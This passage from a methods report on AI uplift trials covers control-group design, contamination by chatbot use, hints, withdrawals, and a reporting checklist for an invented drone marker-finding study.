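A control group using today's web with AI blocked still has YOLO26, three more years of forum answers and the free framework that joins an autopilot to a detector, so its baseline could be higher than a 2023 baseline for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Organisers who use this control should call it "the 2026 web with AI blocked".

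A closer imitation would use archived copies of web pages. Archives miss many pages and videos, and current search engines rank today's pages, so participants would have no good way to search the old ones. The organisers could make several hundred archived manuals and forum threads searchable, but choosing them well would give participants some of the expert help that a prepared kit does. Participants also bring what they have learned since 2023, including anything a chatbot taught them.

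Old software is easier to recover than old web pages, because the projects keep past releases. Running it is the harder part:

- An old autopilot may need an old simulator, which may not run on a current operating system or graphics driver. The organisers would have to save a complete working computer and copy it for everyone.
- Volunteers on forums mostly answer questions about current versions, and their usual advice to someone with an old one is to upgrade. A participant who follows that advice leaves the baseline.
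- A detector that downloads its trained model on first use may fetch a newer file or none at all, so the organisers need their own copy.
- On real aircraft, an old autopilot may not support a newly bought flight controller, and it lacks later fixes. A simulator avoids the first problem.

Freezing versions for the few weeks of a trial avoids these problems, and every study should do it. Using 2023 versions is worth the trouble mainly when the decision refers to that date. Even then, the organisers could first have ten or so beginners try the task, half with the old software and half with the current versions. If the old software is much harder to use, the date matters a lot. If there is no obvious difference, the current versions may be good enough, though a test with ten people would detect only a large difference.

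### People who have stopped working without AI

An organiser can block every AI tool and still have the wrong control group. A threshold with a pre-chatbot baseline assumes people who were used to working without AI, but someone who has used an AI assistant every day for two years and loses it on the morning of the trial is out of practice. Anthropic reports that the Project Fetch control team, whose members used Claude every day, expressed confusion at twice the rate of the other team.

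A control group without AI does not always lose morale. In the eight-week biology trial, which recruited mostly undergraduates, the two groups reported similar frustration and effort throughout. But over time the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. Most participants were learning laboratory work for the first time, so they had no AI-assisted routine to lose. Beginners learning to fly a simulated drone may be in the same position, but people who write code with AI every day probably aren't.

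METR's post of February 2026 describes the best-documented case of people refusing to take part in such a study. METR's first study, with data from early 2025, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The new study covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, only 10 of them from the original group. Those 10 took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

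METR calls these results very weak evidence about the size of the change, because of the people and tasks missing from the data. One programmer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR also says the problem seemed to affect only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias.

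The same selection could shrink the measured uplift in a drone study. Suppose 30% of potential recruits rely on AI and won't enroll because they might be assigned to work without it. If a model would raise their success rate by 50 percentage points and everyone else's by 20, the true average uplift is 29 points, but the study will measure 20.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks. It also considered assigning each programmer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, but expects that more people would refuse. A drone study that gives everyone the same task has to assign people this way.

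### An AI-free control or an openly equipped one

An AI-free control is expensive and loses some of the people who matter most, but it is the only control that measures what AI as a whole has added. Organisers who need one can recruit people who rarely use AI, or give everyone a day or two of practice without it before assigning groups. People who rarely use AI are already used to working without it, but they are a different population. In 2026 they may be older, less interested in software or opposed to AI on principle, so the report should describe them.

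Letting the control group use its everyday tools removes most of the need for policing. The only forbidden tool is the model under test, which participants can't get if the developer hasn't released it. The organisers can also ask participants for their chat logs, which people are more likely to share when they haven't broken a rule.

A study that needs both an AI-free group and a usual-AI group can still include people who refuse to work without AI. Before assigning anyone, the organisers ask each recruit whether they would accept a place in the AI-free group. They randomly divide those who accept among three groups: no AI, their usual AI, and their usual AI plus the new model. They randomly divide those who refuse between the two groups with AI. Comparisons with the AI-free group include only people who accepted it, while the comparison between the two AI groups also includes refusers.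 If the new model helps refusers much more than the others, the comparison with the AI-free group probably underestimates uplift because it leaves refusers out.

### Equal time, training, hardware and hints

Everyone should get the same number of working hours, and the organisers need to decide in advance what counts as working time. If they extend the treated group's session when the model's servers go down for 40 minutes, they should also extend the control group's session when a forum goes down. The simplest rule is to extend a session for failures the organisers caused, but not for those an ordinary user would have to put up with.

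Training is easiest to equalise before random assignment, when the trainers don't know who will be in which group. The biology trial gave everyone its introduction to AI then. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training only the treated group in AI can also teach that group about the subject. In a drone study, a prompting lesson that uses a simulator error as its example would also teach the group about the simulator. The session before assignment should also teach everyone to use the public tools, including how to start the simulator, search the manuals and check which version a page covers.

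Each participant needs the same model of computer, with a graphics card that can run the simulator and the detector together. A slow computer would delay the control group more. The treated group's hosted AI model runs on the developer's servers, so only part of their work would slow down, while a control participant may wait hours for the detector.

Organisers will also want to help people who are stuck, as they did in Project Fetch. A written rule keeps their sympathy from deciding who gets help. It should cover four things:

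1. When a participant gets a hint, for example after 90 minutes without progress on the same subtask.
2. The exact words of the hint, which the organisers write before the trial.
3. That the rule is the same for every group.
4. How to score a participant who has had one.

The organisers can count a subtask completed after a hint as a failure in the main result but let the person go on to later subtasks. This lets them see how participants do on those subtasks without crediting them for the hinted one. The biology trial had a similar rule. After many people failed the opening measuring task, its organisers lowered the score needed to continue on the second day of the trial, and let anyone who still hadn't reached it by day 10 continue anyway. Although they made this change during the trial, it applied to both groups.

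### Analysing a contaminated trial

Even with careful organisers, some control participants will probably use AI, some treated participants will ignore the model, and some people will leave. The main analysis should still compare everyone by assigned group, because random assignment made those groups comparable and people who cheat or leave are rarely typical. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also makes this the main analysis.

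Suppose 20% of a web-only control group would succeed at the marker task without AI, and 60% of the treated group succeeds with the model. Suppose also that one in five control participants secretly uses an equally good chatbot, and 60% of those succeed. The control group's observed success rate is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 28%. The measured uplift falls from 40 points to 32, and the ratio from 3 to 2.1. The study would also need 34 people per group instead of 20 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

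The organisers can estimate what the uplift would have been without contamination by dividing the measured difference by the difference in the share of AI users between the two groups. Here that is 32 ÷ (1.00 − 0.20), which recovers the 40 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of estimate as a check on the main result.

This correction assumes that the chatbot helped as much as the model under test. If the chatbot raised success by only 20 points, the measured uplift would be 36 points and the correction would give 45, which is too high. The correction also needs an accurate count of chatbot users. If only half of them admit using it and the logs miss the rest, the organisers would divide 32 by 0.9 and get about 36, which is too low.

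Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested removing control participants who break the rules, but this can bias the result in either direction. Suppose 60% of the treatment group succeed, 20% of the control group would succeed without cheating, and 20% of the control group cheat. The true uplift is 40 points. If the cheaters were stuck and would all have failed, the remaining control participants succeed 25% of the time and the uplift appears to be 35 points. If the cheaters were the keenest participants and half would have succeeded anyway, the others succeed 12.5% of the time and the uplift appears to be 47.5 points.

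People who leave cause a similar problem. Suppose 45 of 100 people in a prepared-kit control group would finish if everyone stayed, and 75 of 100 finish with the model. Twenty control participants go home when they learn they won't have AI, and five of them would have finished. If the organisers count all twenty as failures, the uplift is 35 points. If they leave them out, it is 25. The true uplift is 30 points, so reporting both figures gives readers a reasonable range.

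The choice between these analyses can decide whether a result looks significant. In the biology trial, the treated group's advantage at growing cells fell just short of significance among everyone assigned, but among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the advantage was 17 points (one-sided p = 0.025).

The direction of the bias is often easier to work out than its size:

| What happened | Measured uplift is probably |
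|---|---|
| Control participants used AI | Too small |
| People who rely on AI refused to take part | Too small |
| Control participants got more hints, and the scoring ignored them | Too small |
| Treated participants hardly used the model | Too small for people who would use it |
| The filter also blocked useful pages without AI | Too large |
| Control participants were out of practice or demoralised | Too large |
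| Control participants left and counted as failures | Too large |

If several of these happened, they may partly cancel, but that should not be assumed. A small result is fairly good evidence of a small effect if every known bias would have exaggerated it, but not if the study had heavy contamination.

### The reporting list

One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something. The claim template from earlier in the report has room for only a short description of the comparison. A one-page list can hold the rest. Here it is for an invented four-group trial of the marker task:

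| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and time | Find a coloured marker in a simulated field and hover above it, in one six-hour session |
| Participants | 400 adults who can program but have never flown a drone, 100 per group; 71% use AI at least weekly |
| Groups | Web-only and prepared-kit controls, each with a matching group that also has model X |
| Model under test | One fixed version of model X with its normal safeguards, in a program that can edit files and run commands |
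| Tools, versions and dates | Kit: PX4 1.16, QGroundControl 5.0 and YOLO26, saved on 2 November 2026. Without the kit, participants chose their own software, and a log lists every program and version |
| Pre-installed for everyone | Operating system, graphics driver, browser and a code editor with AI features off |
| Pre-installed in the kit | The three programs, a simulator and the manuals. The autopilot flew in the simulator, but camera images did not reach the detector |
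| Blocked sites | Control groups: chatbots, AI search summaries and AI coding tools. Everyone: email and messaging. The filter also blocked one robotics forum by mistake for 40 minutes |
| Training | Two hours on the simulator, manuals and AI prompting for everyone, before random assignment |
| Hints | One prepared hint after 90 minutes without progress. Web-only: 12 control, 3 treated. Prepared-kit: 9 control, 2 treated |
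| Logged AI use | 3 web-only and 2 prepared-kit control participants used a chatbot. Every treated participant used model X |
| Withdrawals | 3 web-only and 2 prepared-kit control participants, counted as failures |
| Result, web-only | 20% without the model, 60% with it: 40 points (95% interval 28 to 52), ratio 3.0 |
| Result, prepared-kit | 45% without the model, 75% with it: 30 points (17 to 43), ratio 1.7 |
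| Checks | Corrected for AI use: 41 and 31 points. Counting people who finished after a hint: 37 and 27. If everyone who withdrew had finished: 37 and 28 |

The checks move each result by at most three points, so cheating, hints and withdrawals matter much less here than the choice of control. If the hints had moved the web-only result by 20 points, the organisers would have to say that much of the uplift came from one obstacle.

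Developers sometimes leave out details like these for security or commercial reasons. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from it. A drone study with a harmless task should rarely need this. The developer may want to keep some of the model's settings private, but the control group used public software, so the organisers can publish everything it had.
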